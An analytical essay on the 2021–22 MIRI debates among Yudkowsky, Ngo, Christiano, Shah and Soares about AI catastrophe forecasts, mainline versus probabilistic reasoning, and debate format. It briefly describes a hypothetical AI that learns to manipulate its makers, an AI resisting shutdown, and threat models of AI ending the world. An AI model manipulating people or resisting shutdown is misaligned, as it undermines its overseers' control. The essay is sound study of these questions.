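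The sources of recent progress don't settle the disagreement either. Anthropic said that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than extra computing power, and that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations, training each of those models cost less than about $100 million, far below the $50 billion that Yudkowsky associated with the Paulverse. This seems to fit Yudkowsky's view that ideas matter more than size, but it may also fit Christiano's, because he had always expected large laboratories to find many small improvements, which would also show up as better algorithms. Telling the views apart would require measuring how much of the gain came from a few big ideas.

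Christiano made one economic forecast that could still count against him. He said that making computer hardware and software, including research, would probably account for 10 to 20 percent of GDP by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. If AI takes over that work while the share is still well below 10 percent, it will have done so before the sector grew as large as he expected.

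## Arguing from one expected future or from many possible ones

Yudkowsky often declined to bet on the near future because he found it hard to predict, while Christiano was willing to give probabilities for almost anything. In MIRI's open discussion in early 2022, the LessWrong commenter Vaniver suggested that people disagree about what is worth betting on partly because they picture the future differently. Yudkowsky usually spoke from his mainline, the course of events he most expected, and he and Soares asked for one detailed story in which things went well. The moderates usually had many possible futures in mind and talked about what they couldn't rule out. As a result, each side sometimes answered a claim the other had not made.

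### A hopeful lesson from Covid

On 14 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how governments would respond to AGI. Yudkowsky thought the most anyone could hope for was the level of cooperation the United States and the Soviet Union had reached over nuclear war, when they installed a direct line between their leaders. His simplest guess was that governments would not react in advance, just as they had failed to before the mortgage crisis of 2007. He wasn't sure this was more than 50 percent likely, but he thought it was far more likely than any other possibility described in as little detail.

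Yudkowsky drew a lesson about incompetence from Covid, and Ngo answered with a hopeful one about governments restricting new technology. Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic". He thought Ngo had taken a massive failure and searched for the one abstract description that made it sound as if governments would do exactly the right thing next time, and he said this wasn't sane. Soares warned him about attacking Ngo personally, and said Ngo might not be reasoning the way Yudkowsky imagined. Ngo then said he hadn't meant the hopeful lesson as his main prediction.

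Yudkowsky had judged a possibility as if it were a forecast. Neither man gave a probability, so it was hard to tell how much they disagreed. If Ngo thought severe restrictions on AI were 15 percent likely and Yudkowsky thought 2 percent, they had a real disagreement to pursue. If both thought 5 percent, Ngo was only objecting to which lessons Yudkowsky chose to draw from Covid. A few messages later Ngo suggested dropping the subject of Covid, and they moved on without finding out which was the case.

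Yudkowsky did draw a general lesson first. He contrasted the sentences in political history books with the sentences people produce when they imagine politicians handling a problem well, and said that reality is much worse than people imagine. Vaniver was sorry that the subject had changed at that point, and felt that Ngo had not tried to say what he expected. Ngo answered that history books of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would also leave out "and then we survived the cold war". This is a good objection because a rule that only ever predicts failure would have missed some important successes.

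Vaniver guessed that if Yudkowsky had been forecasting in the 1930s, he would have given nuclear weapons a 3 to 30 percent chance of turning out all right, and that he now gave AGI a 0.03 to 3 percent chance. Yudkowsky hadn't endorsed these figures, but Ngo would have learned more from Yudkowsky's own figures than from the comparison with history books.

### Mainlines and samples

Vaniver asked why people other than Yudkowsky so often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd" instead of speaking from a complete picture of the world. Christiano replied in the MIRI discussion that he did have a complete picture, made up of probabilities, and that he felt it answered many more questions than Yudkowsky's did. He said he often thinks by imagining several whole futures at random. When he notices an inconsistency in them, he learns from it and imagines a new set.

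Someone who imagined 20 futures this way and found an AI treaty in six of them would put the chance of a treaty at about 30 percent, without expecting any one of the 20 to happen. Christiano admitted that nobody can imagine a future in full. He relied on intuitions about which features fit together, and occasionally corrected them by working out an example in more detail.

Shah gave a similar answer. When he said maybe something would happen, he meant it had a non-trivial probability, and he saw no reason to treat a 5 percent possibility as zero. He took "talking about the mainline" to mean picking one future and confidently answering many questions about it. He was happy to do that when someone asked whether rain would make the pavement wet, but he did not understand why anybody would recommend it for something as uncertain as the future of AI.

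But a mainline doesn't have to be probable. If a story has ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 percent. Changing one detail to its opposite gives a story with a 2.7 percent chance, so the original is still four times as likely as the next most likely story. Yudkowsky's guess that governments would not react was a mainline in this sense. Vaniver compared a mainline to a startup's plan, which is useful even if the founders think things will almost certainly not go exactly to plan. Shah said that by this definition he had sometimes been talking about his own mainline, and otherwise about one of his ten or so most likely futures.

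Vaniver also suggested that Yudkowsky could have a confident mainline while refusing to give numbers because the mainline might leave out whatever is hard to predict. For example, it is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. This fits the betting discussions, where Yudkowsky was confident about the ending but not about growth rates or benchmark scores. Ngo thought the roles had been reversed there, with Yudkowsky as the one who wouldn't be specific. Vaniver thought that admitting to having no special knowledge, as Yudkowsky did, was different from being unable to describe how things could go right.

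Christiano gave the most useful explanation of why the two sides misunderstood each other. He said Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that should hold in every plausible future. When someone describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky looks for a feature that violates one of these regularities and calls that feature improbable. The other person already knows that any detailed story is improbable, and assumes Yudkowsky is objecting to a detail they could easily replace.

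Suppose a moderate describes a future in which the US and China sign an AI treaty in Geneva in 2028. An objection to the city or year hardly matters, since the moderate can choose another. But an objection that rival governments never sign such treaties in time applies to every version of the story. Asking for a mainline doesn't reveal which kind of objection a critic is making, so the critic has to say.

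### Yudkowsky's claim about consistent stories

Yudkowsky thought hopeful descriptions of AI were abstract because this let optimists imagine a different AI for each question. On 6 November 2021 he asked Shah to consider an AI that "just helps humans" with alignment research. An optimist asked how powerful it is may briefly imagine it handing over instructions for building molecular machines, and answer that it is very powerful. When asked how safe it is, the same optimist may instead imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof, and answer that it is very safe. Each answer is reasonable for the AI the optimist had in mind. A week later Yudkowsky compared alignment optimists to alchemists who hope for one metal that combines the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal itself.

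That day Yudkowsky also made the general claim that "any consistent reasonable story about underlying mechanisms" gives a less optimistic forecast than people get by freely combining desirable features, though he worried that only a certain kind of life experience could teach this. Shah replied the next day that he didn't understand why this would be true of every such story. He had been reasoning about which properties training selects for, which he didn't think was the same as combining whatever features he liked, though he expected it to look much the same to Yudkowsky.

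Vaniver took up the exchange in the MIRI discussion and defended Yudkowsky's claim with a small correction. A consistent story can't be more optimistic than the best free combination, but it could be equally optimistic. Vaniver had once made the mistake Yudkowsky described, about Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under the theorem, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions with at least three candidates. Vaniver didn't believe it until a comment prompted Vaniver to try to write out a complete voting rule, which lacked some of the properties Vaniver had imagined.

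Shah accepted the abstract point but thought it was too weak to matter. Someone who freely combined the most hopeful features would put the chance of catastrophe at about zero. Shah's estimate was much higher, so Yudkowsky's principle didn't show that the estimate was too low.

### A number both odd and even

Soares illustrated the pessimists' complaint with whole numbers. People can't imagine every whole number, so they think about properties, such as being odd or even. They may then forget which properties are incompatible and claim to be imagining a number that is both odd and even. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't help. They need to produce one number with both properties, and when they try, they discover that they can't. Soares thought that almost nobody visibly tried to do the same for hopeful AGI scenarios by describing one specific scenario with all the properties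 they claimed for it.

Wentworth defended the same technique. Someone who writes down several conditions for a mathematical model can look for one system that satisfies them all. If they find one, the conditions are consistent, and the example often shows which other features the conditions fix and which they leave open. One of the fixed features may turn out to be unrealistic, and Wentworth expected this to be the most common way of finding problems. The example doesn't have to be likely. Shah agreed that the technique was very useful but said he would never have called it a "mainline prediction", so part of the disagreement had been about terminology.

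Shah's hoped-for outcome, which combined a cheap alignment method, near-universal use of it and regulation of the holdouts, shows how much this matters. Suppose each part has a 50 percent chance. If a cheap method would lead to the other two, and they would never happen without it, all three occur together 50 percent of the time. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. But alignment might be cheap only if AGI is easy to build, and in that case too many groups would build it for any method to become near-universal. Cheap alignment and near-universal use would then never occur together, and the chance of all three would be zero.

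| Relation between three conditions, each 50 percent likely | All three hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 50% | 50% |
| They are independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Two of them never occur together | 0% | 100% |

The conditions are equally likely in every row, so their separate probabilities don't determine the chance that all of them hold. Soares was right that people have to check the conditions jointly. But his example doesn't show that the joint probability is low. A single consistent story in which all the conditions hold rules out a probability of zero, and the true figure could still be anything up to 50 percent. The joint probability also depends on how likely each condition is. If each had a 90 percent chance, each would fail 10 percent of the time, so all three would hold at least 70 percent of the time however they were related.

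The right-hand column applies when any one condition would be enough. Some of Shah's reasons for hope were closer to this type. Partial measures might keep AI safe for long enough, or its goals might turn out well without much effort. It can help if such alternatives don't occur together, because one may succeed where another fails.

### Whether the error favours optimism

Shah said he estimates the chance of each feature a solution needs and, by default, multiplies them as if they were independent. Vaniver objected that this method gives a 25 percent chance that a number is both even and odd, when the right answer is zero. Shah replied that it also gives a 12.5 percent chance that a number is both even and divisible by 4, when the right answer is 25 percent because every multiple of 4 is even. Multiplying can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Shah saw no reason to expect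 one error more than the other.

Vaniver and Shah each gave a practical example in the MIRI discussion. Vaniver cited an analysis of plans for growing meat in tanks. By Vaniver's account, larger tanks do better on some criteria and smaller tanks on others, but the forecasts assumed progress on all the criteria at once. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota. A fairly standard training method was enough, even though people had listed the many abilities the program would need, such as long-term planning, teamwork and coping with hidden information, and thought one algorithm was very unlikely to have them all.

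Shah conceded that searching for a solution can produce a bias towards optimism. Suppose a researcher thinks of ten alignment schemes and gives each a 10 percent chance of working. If the schemes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still 10 percent. Shah said he didn't reason as if such schemes were independent.

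Vaniver thought search was the main issue, because people ask whether any solution exists and may then imagine one whose features conflict. This is a fair point for the pessimists, since researchers spend more time on schemes that look promising, and some look promising only because nobody has noticed a conflict. But the size of the error depends on how common such conflicts are in alignment, which examples about meat and Dota can't show.

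### The stories people told

On 13 November, Shah tried to meet the demand for concreteness by describing a training scheme called debate, in which two copies of an AI answer a question, argue about it, and receive rewards according to which answer a human judge prefers. The questions would start with things like mathematical proofs and become harder until the AIs were debating how to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked for a version that people could program immediately, however inefficient, and Shah gave him one. Yudkowsky said this was already more concrete than anything he had managed to get from Christiano.

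It also shifted the disagreement to what a particular method could teach an AI. Yudkowsky said that an AI trained only on text would not become good at designing new technology before a different type of AI ended the world. Shah agreed that his version would be too inefficient to compete, but thought that training on text would eventually produce the necessary kind of reasoning.

Yudkowsky had told his own story a week earlier, about a much larger version of the game-playing program MuZero, trained on video games, text, images and robot tasks. In the story, the program learns enough about people to start manipulating them. Its makers recognise the warning sign but can't fix the underlying problem, and meanwhile AGI gets easier for others to build. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the chat, felt this discussion made more tangible progress than the abstract ones.

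Shah went along with most of the story but wanted to know which wrong goal the AI was pursuing and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction could have guessed what humans would be like. He offered to make up false details, but Shah doubted these would change his mind much. Shah accepted that people sometimes can't describe a disaster well in concrete terms, and that this doesn't make them safe. So it would be inconsistent to treat a gap in a hopeful story as proof that the hope is mistaken.

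In 2022 Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a hopeful story, "full of implausibly concrete details", as an example of a broader class of outcomes they found plausible. Shah offered a detailed document he had written a couple of years earlier about how organisations might deploy AI. One reader objected that the story still needed a miracle, because tools for inspecting the AI would reveal that it planned to kill everyone but wouldn't give its makers a reliable way to change it. Shah agreed that the document barely discussed how intelligence works and didn't address how to change the AI, the step the pessimists thought was nearly impossible.

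### Who had to prove what

Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on the optimists by comparing AI to rocketry. He told Shah that every rocket will explode unless engineers constrain all of it, though people talk as if an explosion requires a special mistake. When engineers misunderstand their design, they don't usually discover that it was stronger than they thought. If alignment is like this, ignorance is a reason to expect failure. Soares suggested the moderates might answer that many things do work out easily, but people pay less attention to them because they soon move on. The comparison also relies on engineers' experience of failed launches, which had no equivalent for AGI.

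Shah thought the pessimists had shown less than they claimed. He often agreed that people would have to solve a given problem to guarantee safety, but not that they would almost certainly die if they didn't. He spent most of the conversation looking for an argument that catastrophe was nearly certain, not merely plausible. When a commenter later treated his story about debate as a plan, Shah said he was instead describing a future in which humanity takes a huge risk without good reason and happens to survive. He told Steven Byrnes that a 50 percent chance of doom in that story seemed plausible, though his own figure might be 30 percent and was very unstable.

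Decisions and forecasts carry different burdens of proof. Anyone who wants to build a superintelligent AI should have to show that it is safe, because even a 30 percent chance of killing everyone is far too high, so it isn't enough for moderates to say that success is possible. But someone who forecasts near-certain catastrophe also needs evidence that hopeful futures are rare, and the lack of a safety guarantee doesn't provide it. One hopeful story doesn't show that such futures are common, either.

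Ngo's caution made it harder to test either forecast. In the September session with Yudkowsky, he described his view as "a broad range of possibilities" in which Yudkowsky was wrong about consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that it might be nicer to debate someone who expected a specific thing to work, but invited Ngo to continue. Ngo then went back to asking about Yudkowsky's views.

Yudkowsky was also reluctant to commit himself. Ngo later recalled that he kept asking whether Yudkowsky thought something was impossible, and Yudkowsky would answer that it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that he meant hard to do correctly on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you. When they discussed the chance of a miracle, Yudkowsky put it at less than 10 percent, but only after saying that he didn't find numbers especially helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one.

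## Why some blamed the live chat format

Yudkowsky gave that figure less than an hour into his session with Ngo on 14 September 2021. Two hours later, Ngo suspected that they were close to "significant diminishing marginal returns from this format". He was willing to continue but wanted to consider other ways of debating. Yudkowsky thought the trouble might be that nobody, including Soares, had taken on the thankless job of stopping every digression into abstractions. A week later, while Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, Christiano complained that Discord was a poor place for a conversation with several threads. If they were right, a better format could have got the two sides further without changing what anyone believed.

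The live chats had hardly any rules. In his chat with Alexander, Yudkowsky said he and the others had been "very much winging it". Soares moderated, but he began Ngo's second session by saying he would again mostly stay out of the way. In a preface to the first log, Yudkowsky called the format experimental. He had come with points to make and Ngo with questions, so Yudkowsky often looked as if he was dodging the questions. He considered this a minor problem, but thought it would have looked better if both men had started by stating their positions.

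### One session, topic by topic

The session of 14 September lasted a little over four hours, including breaks. One reader, summarising MIRI's logs, wrote that it "jumps between a lot of different topics".

| Log time | Topic | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00–11:43 | Recursive self-improvement; the chance of a miracle | Ngo became less sure how much they disagreed |
| 11:47–12:10 | What a utility function assigns values to | Ngo began to formulate a broader objection, then suggested geopolitics |
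| 12:19–12:32 | What to discuss next | Soares set an agenda and called a break |
| 13:03–13:55 | Whether utility theory had predicted anything | Soares thought they were going in a circle; they moved on |
| 14:03–14:22 | How governments would respond to AGI | Ngo steered away from Covid |
| 14:22–14:49 | What AI might do before it kills everyone | Ngo was getting sleepy |
| 14:49–15:10 | Christiano's essay on takeoff | They ran out of time |

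The biggest loss came right after the long break. Before the break, Yudkowsky had asked Ngo which specific idea he had about why consequentialism might not apply to AI, because he worried that he had refuted it in passing without either of them saying so. Ngo replied that he hadn't, and that he had some more specific ideas he could talk about. Soares scheduled these to follow a short account from Yudkowsky of how governments would react. But when they came back, Ngo noticed a message he had missed and asked a question about it, hoping for a quick answer. This started the long argument about predictions, and Ngo never got to his ideas. Yudkowsky was still saying that he wanted to hear them when the session ended.

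Nobody decided to drop this item, so a moderator who held people to the agenda could have saved it. But Soares tried to state Ngo's critique within a week, and Ngo wrote up his own case on 25 September. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay on takeoff later the same day, at Ngo's request. Both subjects got a proper hearing, and the participants still disagreed afterward.

Typing live also made it hard to tell how sure Yudkowsky was. At 14:22 he wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. At 14:38 he wrote that he didn't feel confident about whether people would spend long with AI that could greatly increase world output. He corrected both messages two months later, so Ngo had only the original versions to reply to during the chat. Yudkowsky called the first message incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with a very tentative guess.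 He said the second understated his confidence, because he would be very pleasantly surprised if people had five years with such systems in real use.

### The paraphrase that nobody wrote

At 13:50, near the end of the argument about predictions, Soares said he sensed that they were going in a circle and partly talking past each other. He suggested a five-minute break, after which Yudkowsky would paraphrase Ngo to Ngo's satisfaction and Ngo would do the same for him.

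Yudkowsky answered that he would have more trouble than usual, because "epistemic helplessness is something I find painful to type out". Soares offered to paraphrase both sides. Ngo liked the suggestion but was happy to change the subject. Soares said they might have found a "meta-crux", a disagreement about what people can conclude from a given set of observations. Yudkowsky objected that this was the opposite of being more specific. He expected to have more luck talking people out of particular errors than out of what he called an infinite pit of humble ignorance. Soares took this as a request from both of them to move on and promised to try some paraphrases in his notes, and by 13:55 they were on their break.

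Yudkowsky's reason for not paraphrasing Ngo misstated Ngo's position. Ngo had said a few minutes earlier that he had never argued for feeling helpless. If Yudkowsky had typed out the position he found so painful, Ngo could have told him at once that it wasn't his. Instead, Ngo had time for only one line before the break, saying that he too strongly opposed humble ignorance, though less so than Yudkowsky. The misunderstanding lasted, and in his later comment in Shah and Yudkowsky's log, Ngo still complained that Yudkowsky ascribed "too much modesty epistemology" to him, meaning the view that people should put little trust in their own reasoning when others disagree.

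So dropping the exercise was a real loss, but there probably wasn't time for it. Earlier that month, Ngo and Yudkowsky had needed two days of comments to agree on one sentence of Ngo's summary of Yudkowsky's views, even though Ngo was keen to write it. Yudkowsky had doubted from the start that he could summarise Ngo's views.

A good paraphrase might also have left Soares's meta-crux untouched. Suppose both men agree that if Yudkowsky's theory applies to AI, the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent, and that otherwise it is 40 percent. Yudkowsky thinks that a simple theory that fits evolution and humans deserves 90 percent confidence. Ngo gives it 40 percent because nobody has used it to predict anything surprising. Their chances of catastrophe are then

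0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 percent

and

0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 40 = 62 percent.

Even if each could describe the other's view perfectly, they would still disagree. But they would at least know that the disagreement came from a single number, and they could have argued about how often theories of this kind turn out to be right. Soares had found a promising subject, and Yudkowsky's wish for specifics was no reason to avoid it, because the history of science has plenty of specific cases.

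### Who asked and who answered

Ngo spent most of these sessions asking about Yudkowsky's model. He had warned Yudkowsky on 5 September that if they discussed pivotal acts, he would mostly be saying that they couldn't rule something out, which was "perhaps not the most productive mode of discourse". Yudkowsky replied that on a doomed planet he could spend the rest of his life arguing with people who knew too little to see that they were doomed. He thought it would be wiser to ask Ngo where he believed alignment should be possible because of something he knew, rather than something he didn't know.

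Ngo called this a fair point, but objected to the way Yudkowsky had set up the whole debate, saying that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". Under that framing, people can survive only by performing one extraordinary feat, so the optimist has to name the feat. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the objection, then suggested keeping to one line of discussion so that the log would be fit to publish. Ngo agreed to work within the framing for the time being.

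The arrangement gave Yudkowsky little to attack. It also let Ngo's doubts stay vague, so Yudkowsky kept guessing wrong about what they were. Writing a document helped. When Ngo shared it on 25 September, he said he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views" and had now tried to put forward more of his own beliefs.

But the chat format alone doesn't explain the imbalance, which also appeared in written comments with the roles reversed. In the comments on one of the takeoff discussions, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what AI would be able to do within five years. Christiano said he disliked a game in which he had to say things while Yudkowsky predicted nothing and probably wouldn't engage with the numbers. In both pairs, one person thought the other should commit first. Requiring each side to open with its own forecast would have addressed this more directly than changing the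 medium.

### Calls for concreteness

On 14 September Yudkowsky asked for more specific discussion three times: before the long break, after the argument about predictions, and as they were finishing. He wanted at least one session only on concrete details, because people often learn more about an abstract question that way. Twenty minutes later he added that he was a little surprised at how badly he had followed his own advice, and nominated Soares to point it out if he did so again.

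The session has one good example of what he had in mind. At 14:29 Ngo asked for the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky ruled out before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky talked about GDP for several minutes, and Ngo twice had to say he hadn't asked about it. Soares then restated Yudkowsky's view, saying he denied there would be any long period with "half-capable" AI. Two minutes later Yudkowsky named a task he didn't think anyone could get an AI to do without the world ending: making two strawberries that were identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, and putting them on a plate.

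Ngo found this useful and called it a reasonable bar. But he was tired, and judging by the time he had given on 5 September, it was nearly midnight where he was. He asked to wrap up in ten minutes and raised Christiano's essay while he thought about the strawberries. They didn't return to the strawberries that day. An earlier start would have helped more here than a stricter moderator.

Ngo's more basic doubt about banning abstractions was that some of them were "doing a lot of work". Yudkowsky expected catastrophe because he thought a simple pattern lay behind many kinds of competent behaviour. A moderator who let him discuss only strawberries and governments would have excluded that reason. Yudkowsky had also explained on 8 September why correcting specific errors didn't get him far. He compared the people he argued with to inventors of perpetual motion machines. When he talked them out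 of one design, they came back with another, until the design was too complicated for them to follow the refutation. He didn't know how to teach the general principle, so he was "falling back on talking about it at the meta-level".

### Tone and the audience

Some of Yudkowsky's messages were harsh. He said that many "non-Eliezers" lacked the skill of jumping ahead to a predictable conclusion. He also addressed Ngo as "the evenhanded judge that you are" when accusing him of holding Christiano's essay to a lower standard. Soares stepped in only once that day, when Yudkowsky called one of Ngo's suggestions not sane.

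There is little sign that this drove Ngo away, since he kept answering the substance and returned for another session in October. Under the published log, Yudkowsky agreed with a commenter who had praised Ngo's patience, and said that Ngo was in many ways an innocent bystander to remarks aimed mainly at other people. Ngo replied that it wasn't a problem and that he shared many of the same frustrations.

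The remark about bystanders points to a different problem. In 2021 Yudkowsky was debating in front of spectators and for publication, and he was partly answering opponents from earlier years, whose views the person in front of him didn't hold. He had described the danger of an audience himself that morning, when he looked back on his 2008 debate with Hanson. He thought his underlying mistake had been to let an audience that was nodding along to Hanson influence him. He had concentrated on how Hanson might be right and how to win people over, and neglected the possibility that AI would advance even faster than he was claiming.

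### The secrecy dilemma

Publication also limited what Yudkowsky could use as evidence. On 5 September he said he was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to build AGI. On 14 September he said anybody who really knew what kind of breakthrough would lead to AGI should tell "very few carefully selected people" and keep it out of a public dialogue.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's session of 4 October, Soares asked Yudkowsky either to clarify or to back down from his claim that learning the details of general intelligence would shift people's views in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky couldn't prove this by presenting his own theory, because the theory would have to be true to prove anything, and a true one would be too dangerous to publish.

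Yudkowsky kept some details secret and argued that listeners should change their minds without hearing them. This can be right in principle, because a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after learning more. Someone who gives a claim a 30 percent chance, and thinks the details are equally likely to move them to 50 or to 10, should stay at 30. If they instead expect the details to move them to 50 in nearly every case, they should be near 50 now. But they need some reason to expect this, and Yudkowsky's reasons were part of what he was keeping secret. What Ngo had learned for himself had moved him in the opposite direction.

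Yudkowsky later tried another approach. He suggested that Ngo imagine a particular wrong model of intelligence and work out what it would imply, apparently because he thought even a false theory could be instructive. Ngo described two models of scientific discovery, one in which it takes deliberate, goal-directed effort and another in which it comes from flashes of insight that have little to do with pursuing goals. Yudkowsky told him that the first was true and the second false. He compared Ngo to someone who sees the hands of a watch move at different speeds and assumes the hands are unconnected because the gears are hidden. Ngo replied with a comparison to a sports coach and a player, then remarked that the discussion had become very abstract.

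Secrecy was therefore one cause of the abstraction that everyone complained about. Yudkowsky used abstract arguments in place of the theory he wouldn't publish, and a moderator who banned them would have taken away that substitute.

A private conversation could have avoided the dilemma, but Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI, so Yudkowsky may not have wanted to tell him. Yudkowsky could also have published a cryptographic fingerprint of a written statement and revealed the text once other people had discovered the same thing. This would have given later readers something to check, but it wouldn't have helped Ngo in 2021. Their discussion of nanotechnology did help a little. In it, Yudkowsky listed steps such as finding new ways to represent a problem, which he hoped were too vague to help AI developers.

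The secret, which concerned how to build AGI, also covered only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky openly discussed MIRI's failed attempts to make an AI accept shutdown, and Shah knew about those attempts and still disagreed.

### What a stricter moderator could have changed

The best evidence for active moderation comes from 21 September. Christiano and colleagues had been arguing about whether AI would advance in jumps, which Christiano thought was his biggest disagreement with Yudkowsky. Cotra doubted this, because she recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years to go from subhuman to superhuman, and Christiano believed it would take roughly a couple of years. She asked both how likely they thought each end of that range was.

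Within three minutes, Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two hours would come after one that could do it in two years. They disagreed about whether the gap between the two would be more than two years. Christiano guessed that the time required was halving every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years at that rate, so the slower AI would finish long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky didn't think the gap was clearly more than two years. They didn't resolve this, but they now had a much more precise question than whether progress is jumpy.

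A shared document might have helped them with the next step. One reader was frustrated that Christiano seemed to be insisting on continuous change and Yudkowsky on sudden events, when a simple equation could produce both. In the reader's model, the yearly improvement in AI is a fixed amount contributed by humans plus an amount that grows with the AI's own quality:

improvement per year = *h* + *r* × quality.

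If quality starts at zero, *h* is 1 and *r* is 0.1, AI improves by about 1 point in the first year, 2.6 in the tenth and 19 in the thirtieth, without any break in the curve. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and said his failure to bring it up was mostly a failure of communication. But he also said he hadn't had much luck offering Yudkowsky quantitative models, so he didn't expect better presentation to be enough.

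During a break on 4 October, Soares offered to moderate more firmly. He proposed a much more concrete discussion of how things could go right according to Ngo, and volunteered to beep whenever someone wasn't concrete enough. He renewed the offer to enforce concreteness when they finally turned to this. Ngo was cautious because his model didn't predict much about how different groups would respond to AI. He expected better options to appear as people learned more, just as plans for nuclear arms control improved once people understood how uranium is enriched.

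They spent the next 45 minutes on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and computer chips, and reached one conditional agreement. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a task 44-fold in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that governments controlling all the AI chips could keep AGI locked up for that long, provided that nobody was tempted to make it more powerful and everyone knew exactly where the danger began. He didn't think real AGI would meet those conditions. Ngo concluded that he needed to develop concrete governance plans, which he expected to take quite a long time even though it was in some sense his full-time job.

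Soares hardly moderated. Between offering to do so and thanking the participants at the end, he sent one message, about whom one of Ngo's questions was addressed to. The session is therefore weak evidence about how strict moderation would have worked. Even a strict moderator, though, couldn't have made Ngo describe plans he didn't yet have.

The participants kept returning to the same question in any case. Ngo raised it sixteen minutes into the first session, when he identified the danger of using AI for alignment research as his crux. On 14 September Soares raised a broader version, whether AI that isn't dangerous could end the period of greatest risk, but the others went on to talk about governments. He raised it again after the session on 4 October, adding politics as another possible way to end that period. A stricter moderator could have kept them on the question from the start and saved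 several hours. But by October Soares suspected that they couldn't make progress until Ngo had thought more about governance.

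## What participants and readers said afterwards

On 12 November 2021, more than five weeks after his last session with Yudkowsky, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. His comment appears at the end of Shah and Yudkowsky's log. Few of the others were as precise. Most cared more about whether the participants understood each other, or whether readers had benefited, than about whether anyone had changed sides.

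| Who and when | Agreement | A crux or test | Understanding | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, November 2021 | Moved about 15 percent | Hoped someone would find clearer cruxes | Expected little from more debating | Hoped some could rederive Yudkowsky's conclusions |
| Christiano, late 2021 | Perhaps best to agree to disagree | Preferred bets to more argument | Mostly knew Yudkowsky's position | – |
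| Yudkowsky, late 2021 to February 2022 | – | Pictures of the future, but few bets | Unhappy to leave a major question unanswered | Could judge later who had sounded right |
| Shah, November 2021 to early 2022 | Not his aim | Named a possible crux, too late to discuss it | Could state Yudkowsky's view much better | – |
| Bensinger, early 2022 | – | – | – | Wanted readers to respond with their own views |
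| Soares, 2023 | An unrealistic aim | People already agree on most of what is cheap to test | Clashes can expose weak arguments | Arguments can persuade bystanders |

### How far they moved

Ngo's figure is hard to interpret because he didn't say where he had started. If he had given catastrophe a 40 percent chance and thought Yudkowsky gave it 95 percent, moving 15 percent of the way toward Yudkowsky's view would have brought him to about 48 percent. Most of the shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. Ngo didn't find Yudkowsky's core ideas about intelligence too implausible, but he didn't think they were compelling enough to support everything Yudkowsky built on them.

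The two men had spent much less time on coordination. On 14 September they argued for nearly three times as long about utility theory's predictions as about governments. Ngo may have been easier to persuade on coordination because, as he had admitted on 4 October, he had no detailed plans of his own to defend. He already had a case on intelligence, which he had set out in September in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. It started from the observation that AIs had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need.

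A single argument could also move him in two directions. On 4 October he said he wasn't sure he had learned much about Yudkowsky's model in the latest round. Forty minutes later, their discussion of nanotechnology had made him more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump. But it also made him expect AGI to take longer, and he became more hopeful because that would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

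Christiano was less patient. In comments to Yudkowsky on LessWrong in late 2021, he wrote that he felt he mostly knew Yudkowsky's position and that arguing it out was "incredibly slow going". He thought betting was probably more promising, but he also found it very plausible that they should just agree to disagree. He admitted that he had challenged Yudkowsky to bet partly out of irritation. Yudkowsky's reading of his takeoff essay had struck him as condescending, and he had wanted a nice way to show that Yudkowsky was more wrong than right. Yudkowsky's tone therefore affected how Christiano argued, though it doesn't seem to have put Ngo off.

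Yudkowsky was more cheerful in the same exchange. He agreed that they were only drawing pictures of the future and hadn't made a decent set of bets. But he thought that having pictures at all was "a lot of progress", because someone could look back in five years and work out who had sounded right. Five years have now passed, and there is no clear winner because the pictures were too vague.

When a reader asked in early 2022 what the conversations had been for, Shah said he had wanted to learn how Yudkowsky's model of AI worked. Changing his own probability of doom had not been one of his goals. He thought that coming away with a new model he believed would probably matter more than the rest of his work in a year, since Yudkowsky's model implied that Shah's research was useless. He hadn't particularly expected to come away with one. He couldn't point to specific changes in his views, but he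 said he was bad at noticing them.

### Understanding without agreement

Shah was confident that he had become much better at passing an *ideological Turing test* for Yudkowsky's view, which means stating the view so well that its holders would accept the statement as their own. Soares had given him such a test on 7 November, during the conversation with Yudkowsky. He asked Shah which parts of the alignment problem would remain, and why they were hard, if the designers simply told an AI to work out what people really want. Shah posted an answer a quarter of an hour later, and Soares called it "passable". The only point he said it left out was that a mistake on the first real try tends to kill you.

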